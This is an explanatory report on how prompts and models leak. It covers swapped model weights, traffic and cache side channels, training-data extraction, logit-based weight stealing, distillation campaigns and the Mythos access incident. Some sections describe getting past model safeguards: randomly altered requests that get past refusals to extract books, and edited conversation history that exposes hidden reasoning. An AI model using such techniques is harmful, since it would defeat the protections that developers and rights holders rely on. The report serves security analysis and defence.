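Customers may not get the model they asked for. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) describes how an intruder replaced a hosted DeepSeek model with a publicly available copy modified to remove its refusals. The copy performed as well as the original on two tests of ability, but on one safety test it refused only one of 100 harmful prompts, while the original refused 98. A customer who relied on the model's refusals could therefore have received dangerous answers for two days. Prime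 Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded prompts. Hugging Face had to check for the same kind of tampering after its own break-in.

Keeping weights closed reduces the number of hosts but gives the model's owner more control over the terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large US utility cancelled a test of Anthropic's Fable because Anthropic would not agree to an irrevocable zero data retention (ZDR) policy. With an open-weight model, the utility could have looked for another host or run the model itself.

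Closed weights also do not prevent customers from sending their prompts through an untrustworthy relay, which can read them. In the router study, the researchers set up deliberately weak relays, which other people then used for 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The relays received 99 leaked credentials.

### Running a model at home

A customer can keep prompts off other companies' servers by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its break-in. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs such models on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

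Self-hosting also gives the customer more to protect. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, calls self-hosting "a false comfort" if a company thinks it solves the whole problem. The customer's own staff must secure the system and fix flaws like those in Ollama and vLLM. A small team may do this worse than a good provider, so self-hosting, though safer against a dishonest provider, is not necessarily safer against an outside attacker.

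Customers who stay with hosted models can choose their providers explicitly, avoid marketplaces and plant their own canaries. They can also use software that removes passwords and keys before a prompt leaves the company, which would have stopped a thief from using the credentials in most of these cases. But these filters look for known formats, so they would not recognise a confidential contract or a plan to buy another company.

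### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, one of the measures at RAND's fourth security level, offers a technical alternative to relying on a provider's promise. The protected hardware encrypts the model's data in memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. It also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside.

Miller explains how this can protect a prompt. The provider publishes the source code of its system and a digital fingerprint of the finished program. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks that the fingerprint matches the one in the certificate. It then encrypts the prompt so that only the checked program can decrypt it, and a router in between can pass it on but not read it. If the program does not store or forward prompts, the customer has evidence of this that does not depend on the provider's word.

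Such a system would have stopped the marketplace sellers from logging readable prompts if customers had checked the certificates. It could also have revealed the swap at Prime Intellect if the certificate had covered the weights as well as the program. Closed models can use it too, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Customers could then hide their prompts from a model's owner without getting the weights.

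But an attestation only shows which program is running, and that program may have flaws. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to run code on a server at NEAR AI, which offers confidential inference. On November 8, 2026, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users from a connected system. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and says it now examines the software inside the protected environment as rigorously as the environment itself.

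Phala, where an attacker took over a server in October, also offers only confidential inference. Miller estimates that these hosts handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the recent cases. There are too few cases to show that confidential computing makes a host less safe, but it does not replace ordinary software security.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on hardware-protected environments from Intel and AMD. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations. A dishonest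 host with such a key could sign a valid-looking attestation for a machine on which it can read every prompt.

An attacker needs physical access to the server to do this, so an intruder who comes in over the network, as at NEAR AI, could not use the device. But the machine's owner has that access, so confidential computing protects customers less against a small, unknown host than against an outside thief, unless they have some reason to trust whoever controls the building.

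## Prompts inferred from encrypted traffic and shared caches

The routers and hosts in the Dragos study could read prompts because they decrypted them, but outsiders can learn something about a prompt without decrypting anything. They can watch the encrypted answer travel over the network, or send a provider a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. Both methods use a side channel, a signal that a system gives off during normal operation, so neither needs a break-in or a misbehaving model.

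### What packet sizes reveal

Most apps show a model's answer token by token as it arrives, so the server sends it in many small encrypted pieces. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides the words but adds only a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so the size of an encrypted piece reveals the length of the text inside. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government can record the sizes of the pieces and the times between them.

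McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such a recording is enough to identify a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every query unique, so that stored computation from earlier queries would not distort the timing. They trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

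McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the share of its alarms that were right, averaged over all settings from strict to loose. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. They write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their table shows only 13 at 98% or more. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. The best classifiers scored 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

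The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, because anyone can collect training data for the attack by sending questions to the same service and recording the encrypted replies.

### When the topic is rare

In that test, nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering, but a real eavesdropper would be looking for a much rarer topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the watched topic, a detector that flags all of those and 0.1% of the others will give about ten false alarms for each correct one, so only about 9% of its alarms will be right.

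McDonald and Bar Or project far better results at the same ratio. For 17 models, a detector strict enough to catch only 5% to 20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. For eight of these models, it would still raise none when catching half of the targets.

But the test was too small to establish this. The paper's figures imply that the test included about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and a projection of 100% means the detector flagged none of them. A detector that catches 20% of the targets can raise at most one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations if even half of its alarms are to be right. Zero false alarms in 2,300 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, at which fewer than 2% of the alarms would be right. For three OpenAI models, the projection drops from 100% to 10.5% when the detector has to catch 50% of the targets instead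 of 20%, and a single false alarm in the test is enough to cause that drop.

*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the research, acknowledges that the volume and variety of the data limit these projections, but still reasonably calls the attack a practical threat. Even the detector in the example above would narrow 10,000 conversations to 11, which the police could investigate by other means. Several alarms about the same person would be stronger evidence than one. The attack also improved with more training data, which a government could easily collect.

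### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. In August, OpenAI began adding a field of random text to each piece of a streamed answer, so that the piece's size no longer shows the length of its tokens. Mistral made a similar change in September, and Microsoft did so in October for the models on its Azure cloud. xAI also fixed the problem. Cloudflare, which runs models on its own network, had already added padding in 2024 after an attack that reconstructed answers from token lengths. Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied.

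The researchers measured three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect than most models:

| Fix | Attack's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% to 92.9% | A little extra data |
| Batching: five tokens per packet | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps, after a short wait |
| Dummy packets among the real ones | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

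Microsoft considers the risk on Azure no longer practical after padding, although the score fell by less than five points. Microsoft may be right, because small losses in accuracy matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, one model scored 93.4%, but only 2.3% of alarms were projected to be correct when a tenth of the targets were caught. However, the comparison is rough because the two tests used different data, and Microsoft was judging its own fix.

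Batching works better for most other models, but batch size doesn't reliably predict how well it works. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent 4.4 tokens at a time on average, and the attack still scored 99% on them.

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, padding is on by default, but customers who trust the network can turn it off to save bandwidth. Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider with a fix, use a VPN or have the whole answer sent at once. The last option removes most of the pattern but makes the user wait for the full answer.

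### Do the traffic fixes hold?

Padding protects only the connection on which the provider adds it. Many companies build their own chatbot on another company's model. The chatbot's server receives the padded answer, extracts the text and streams it to the user in new packets, usually without padding. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a chatbot on GPT-4o and asked it medical and legal questions, each on one of ten topics. They correctly identified the topic of 92% of the medical questions and 89% of the legal ones from the encrypted traffic. Of the seven kinds of deployment they examined, only the model developers' own chat sites, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had a full defence.

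Padding also does not hide timing. Some systems produce several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict, so the number that arrive together depends on what the model is writing. When Zhang and colleagues simulated padding, the accuracy of their attack fell to that of one using these groups alone. For GPT-4o that was no better than guessing, but for DeepSeek's API the attack still identified 73% of the medical topics and 54% of the legal ones. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study that used the same kind of signal to recognise individual queries. The attack was right 24% to 99.6% of the time, depending on how the system predicted tokens, compared with 2% for guessing. The study also proposes and tests several fixes, including padding and a form of batching.

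Zhang and colleagues also claim to recover whole conversations, with an average success rate of 95%. That figure overstates the danger, because they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. Their medical prompts followed a template, so looking up an earlier conversation with similar traffic gave a prompt 94% similar in meaning. Their full method raised this to at most 96%.

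Their experiments also show how much the weights would help an eavesdropper. The attack uses a local model to write candidate answers that fit the observed packet sizes. When the researchers replaced an exact copy of the target model with a different model that splits text into tokens similarly, the quality of the recovered text fell by less than 10%.

Later work confirms that unprotected servers still leak. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. They could tell which of six kinds of task, such as coding or summarising, a prompt involved with 76.7% accuracy. But they ran small open-weight models on their own server, so their results are weak evidence about the padding at OpenAI or Microsoft. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching have made the earlier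 token-length attack ineffective. It also presents a new attack that adds instructions to the prompt so that the answer's traffic forms a pattern an observer can read. The fixes therefore seem to work against the attack that prompted Cloudflare's change, but the best evidence on Whisper Leak is still Microsoft's own test.

### How a shared cache gives away a prompt

Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt, which takes time and computing power. In most chat models, the result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the results for that part are identical, so a provider can store them in a cache and reuse them. Reusing them makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner and lowers the provider's costs. OpenAI, for example, gives a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models.

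If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins and send that text. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such sharing. One account, the "victim", sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending, and the researchers measure the time until the first token of the answer. For comparison, the second account also sends new random prompts. The researchers repeat each measurement 250 times.

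Network delays make any single reply time unreliable, so the researchers compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of replies in each set that had arrived by each point in time, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Without a shared cache, both sets come from the same distribution, so the gap should be small. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

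Tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024 found caches shared between unrelated customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within each customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

The test also let the researchers infer the basic design of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not published. They could do this because only some model designs allow the start of a prompt to be reused.

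After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The paper does not list all five, but OpenAI fixed its embedding model before publication. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that different organisations never share caches.

### Sharing returns through routers

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that the fix held for customers who connected directly, with all three providers keeping separate accounts apart. But customers who went through OpenRouter shared caches at all three, because OpenRouter used its own account for everyone. At Groq, every test prompt from one customer was in the cache for another, while at OpenAI this happened 4.8% of the time. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own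 provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that the problem remained in the summer of 2026. Of 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter, 13 gave a clear result, and 12 of these shared a cache between customers. Five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, also mixed customers' caches by default. A router can't easily avoid this by opening more accounts. Anthropic, for example, separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a router with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share a workspace.

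Many providers report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, so Sun and colleagues did not need to measure time. An attacker can use these counts to check whether some customer is using a particular confidential document or set of instructions, but not to identify the customer.

Reading unknown text is much harder. Gu and colleagues could not recover it, partly because each guess enters the cache and spoils later measurements. Sun and colleagues managed it once under favourable conditions, recovering eight secret words in a row when there were only four candidates for each. This took 258 requests, including the controls. With 2,048 candidates per word, they estimate it would take about 98,000 requests.

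### What it costs to close the cache leak

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to caches that look up entries by their text alone. The remedy is to tie each entry to the customer who created it. Gu and colleagues expected this to cost little, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. But coding agents start every prompt with thousands of tokens of the same public instructions. Sun and colleagues combined real chat conversations with such instructions and estimated that separate caches would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared one. Sharing only the public instructions, and caching everything after them separately, would raise the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

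A provider could instead keep the shared cache and hide the difference in speed. It could delay every cached reply so that it takes as long as an uncached one. This would still save computing power, but customers would lose the faster replies. Random delays work less well because an attacker can average them out over many requests. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) calculates that random delays would have to average 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying only replies to suspected attackers, which spares ordinary users but depends on recognising the attack. None of these delays would help if the provider still reported the number of cached tokens.

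Separate caches are therefore the more reliable fix, and vLLM already supports them by letting the server's operator attach a secret label to each customer's cache entries. But none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered routers an equivalent with a security guarantee, so for now a router's customers are safest using their own provider keys.

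## What can be extracted through ordinary queries: text, parameters and behaviour

Side channels can reveal what other customers ask a model. A customer can also learn about the model itself by sending ordinary questions and studying the answers, because every answer depends on the weights. Researchers have recovered passages of training text and one layer of a model's weights this way. US developers accuse Chinese competitors of collecting millions of answers from their models to copy the models' capabilities.

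### Passages of training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. It picks up only general patterns from most of that text, but it can reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The weight file contains no readable copy of these passages, so anyone who wants one has to get the model to write it out.

Chat models rarely reproduce their training data by accident. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, then used in ChatGPT, short random snippets of text to continue. Only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages that they could match to text from the web. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began writing unrelated text, some of it copied from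 its training data.

The researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised details in 16.9% of them. Where an output seemed to contain personal details, they were genuine 85.8% of the time. The attack did not work on any other hosted model the researchers tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

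In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get whole books out of four newer hosted models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many versions of the request with random changes to spelling and capital letters until one worked. They then asked for more repeatedly, without supplying any further text from the book.

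They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests until one worked | Requests to continue | Share of the book recovered | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
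| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but these are extreme cases. Most of the researchers' attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, even though they mostly chose books that an earlier study had found in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. They also warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they used different settings for each.

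GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The model had memorised text that its safeguards blocked. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their method on September 9, 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

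An attacker who has the weights can extract text more reliably. In the earlier study, researchers got Llama to reproduce nearly all of the same Harry Potter book, with the same result every time, because they controlled how the model chose each token. Customers of a hosted model have much less control. Keeping the weights private therefore makes extraction harder and more expensive, but it is not much of a barrier, since extracting three-quarters of a novel cost $2.44.

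### What this means for private data

Private data can leak this way only if the developer trained the model on it. The contact details that Nasr and colleagues found probably came from public web pages. A company that trains a model on its customers' emails or medical records takes a greater risk, because anyone who can query the model can try to extract them. Nasr and colleagues advise against using language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards.

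The experiments provide no evidence about data that never enters the weights, such as emails that Copilot retrieves or prompts that a provider stores but does not use for training.

The experiments also do not show that an attacker could obtain a particular private document. Nasr and colleagues could not choose which text they extracted. Ahmed and colleagues targeted specific books, but they knew how each text began, and the books were famous ones that probably appear in many places in the training data. A memo that appears only once is much harder to extract. Most phone numbers do not come out either, but a leak still matters to the person whose number does.

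Memorisation also matters for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. They add that OpenAI has appealed. If other courts agree with the ruling, a developer could be liable for memorised text in its model's weights even if its filters stop every attempt to extract it.

### The last layer of the weights

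Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes these scores from a hidden vector **h**, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The model's last layer is a matrix of weights **W**, with one row for each token. The model multiplies **W** by **h** to get the scores, **z** = **Wh**.

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but only 8,192 numbers in its hidden vector, so its token scores can vary in at most 8,192 independent ways. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to recover the last layer of hosted models.

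A toy model with four tokens and two hidden numbers is enough to show how the attack works. Each of the last three columns lists the scores for one prompt:

| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt 1, **h** = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, **h** = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, **h** = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The column of scores for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1, and the column for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is 2, so the attacker knows that the hidden vector has two numbers. For a real model, the attacker collects thousands of columns and finds the point at which new ones stop increasing the rank.

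In practice, rounding errors make every column slightly different from any combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks the data into independent directions and measures how much each contributes. The contributions drop sharply after the last real direction. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden size is 2,048, the method estimated 2,047.

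The scores also reveal the last layer in a scrambled form. The columns for prompts 1 and 2, placed side by side, equal **WG**, where **G** is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker cannot work out **G** from the scores, because a model with the last layer **WG** and the hidden vector **G**⁻¹**h** would produce the same scores (**WG** × **G**⁻¹**h** = **Wh**). The attack therefore recovers **W** up to a linear transformation.

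Providers of hosted models do not normally show customers all of a model's scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's API gave customers the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let them add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, so that the top five contained those four and the token that was already the most likely, which served as a reference.

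Each log-probability is a token's score minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from another token's removes that term and leaves the difference between their scores, plus *B*. The attacker knows *B* and can subtract it, so repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's score relative to the reference.

Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of its babbage model for $12. They found the hidden size of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 to $800 each, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the sizes were correct.

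But the last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The method does not extend to earlier layers, because the steps between them are not simple matrix multiplications. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory how to copy complete models, but for a simpler class that generalises the hidden Markov models of early language processing.

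Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. But the hidden size suggests how large the whole model is, which a developer may want to keep secret. The leak is therefore more like a loss of know-how than a theft of weights.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can stop the attack by removing the logit bias feature, but some customers use it to control a model's output. Letting them ban particular tokens instead would meet some of their needs without revealing any scores. Refusing requests that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores could also stop the attack, but would make the scores less useful to everyone.

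### Copying behaviour by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A developer collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's weights so that it answers similarly. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The student learns to do some of the same things as the teacher, although its weights differ and its size and design may too. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

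In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and names four more companies.

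| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

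Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly got access through resellers that create accounts in bulk. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before an answer, because these show a student model how to reach the answer. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers Claude had already completed.

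Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, shared payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these findings without Anthropic's records. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when its article appeared. The Chinese government rejects the wider US allegations and has threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

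OpenAI has also made accusations. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 12 letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two models were not available until later in 2025.

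The campaigns may also have exposed the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers' requests. The requests included internal company documents and working passwords, and customers had no way of knowing that these would reach a US company.

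Some people dispute that distillation is theft. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins, and Computer Weekly notes that US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The novels that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude lend some support to that complaint. But using fake identities and stolen payment cards is fraud, whatever one thinks of training on a model's answers. US law offers Anthropic limited help. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that in June export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

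### How much does distillation transfer?

The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". The Brookings Institution, a US think tank cited by Just Security, more cautiously says distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to US models with far less computing power.

The number of exchanges would not show how much the student model improved even if every exchange had produced a new training example, and many did not. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems.

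Anthropic has more direct evidence from its own experiments. It found that distillation substantially improved a student's coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillation could also help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic gives no figures. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

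The developer of a student model also needs engineers, computing power and a capable model to start from. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Distillation, like stolen know-how, therefore mainly helps companies that can already build good models.

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US testing centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber skills from leading US models while developing it. If so, skills that US companies had kept behind accounts and filters are now partly available to anyone who downloads GLM-5.3. Defenders can benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used an earlier GLM model to investigate its break-in.

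### Limits on queries and accounts

Limiting the number of queries would do little to protect training text. Gemini reproduced most of a Harry Potter book in 171 requests, as many as an ordinary user might send in a week. Recovering ada's last layer required up to 20 million queries, which can be sent in about two weeks at 1,000 a minute. A limit would slow that attack and make it easier to notice, but would not prevent it.

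Distillation needs millions of queries, but attackers can spread them over many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A programmer running a coding agent might also make that many in a day, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also block some paying customers.

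Providers therefore have to find linked accounts. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, matching timing and many similar prompts on the same narrow skill. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts. But when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

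Account checks also do not stop a developer from buying transcripts of real customers' conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to record customers' exchanges with US models.

### Limits on what the model reveals

Hiding the most valuable output works better than counting requests. Claude now shows only summaries of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that newer measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Attackers had been editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, so new API accounts can no longer make such edits with the latest models. Two classifiers also screen for attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic charges for some of the requests they block.

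The estimate covers only reasoning extracted from Claude, and only when Anthropic recognises the extraction. Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers or use another provider's model. Zhipu, for example, gave up on extracting cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. One developer's defences therefore do more to protect its own model than to stop the skill from spreading.

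OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement. The share of its automated attacks that recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a rate that low could matter if an attacker can reuse the attacks that succeed. Anthropic saw one company try more than 12,000 extraction requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

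If the defences work, they will also test how much distillation matters. The US agencies' view will look stronger if the Chinese developers fall further behind over the next year. If they keep pace, distillation was probably less important than the agencies think, unless purchased transcripts have replaced those the defences blocked.

These measures also affect legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's safeguards, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Developers have to change any software that edits earlier messages. Until they do, Anthropic lets the system discard the affected reasoning, but warns that this can greatly increase the tokens they pay for.

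The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This seems worse than blocking them, because a customer who is wrongly suspected will notice a block and can complain, but may rely on slightly worse answers without finding out.

Output filters are less effective at protecting training text because attackers can ask for a book in small pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused some requests for long passages but answered requests for shorter ones.

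### Removing text before training

The only certain way to prevent the extraction of a text is to leave it out of the training data. Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none could continue it. Developers can find and remove phone numbers, passwords and medical records from their data before training. This protects people even if someone later steals the weights, but any detail they miss may still end up in the model.

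Removing duplicates from the training data is a less certain remedy. It should help, because a model has more chances to memorise repeated text. But Nasr and colleagues found that two sizes of the open model Pythia produced slightly more memorised text when trained on deduplicated data. At the larger size, the share of memorised tokens was 0.596% with deduplication and 0.548% without. Two small models are not enough to show that deduplication is useless, and the process may have missed passages that appear inside many different documents. A developer that wants to protect a particular kind of private data should still remove the data itself rather than rely on removing extra copies.

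## Restricted access without stolen weights: the Claude Mythos incident

Anthropic checks accounts to keep distillers away from models that most people can pay to use. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview further, to selected organisations. A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access on the first day without obtaining the weights.

### How the group got in

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it on their own products. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to about 40 companies, including Apple and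 Microsoft.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and one unnamed source. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the documents included screenshots, and the source also gave a live demonstration.

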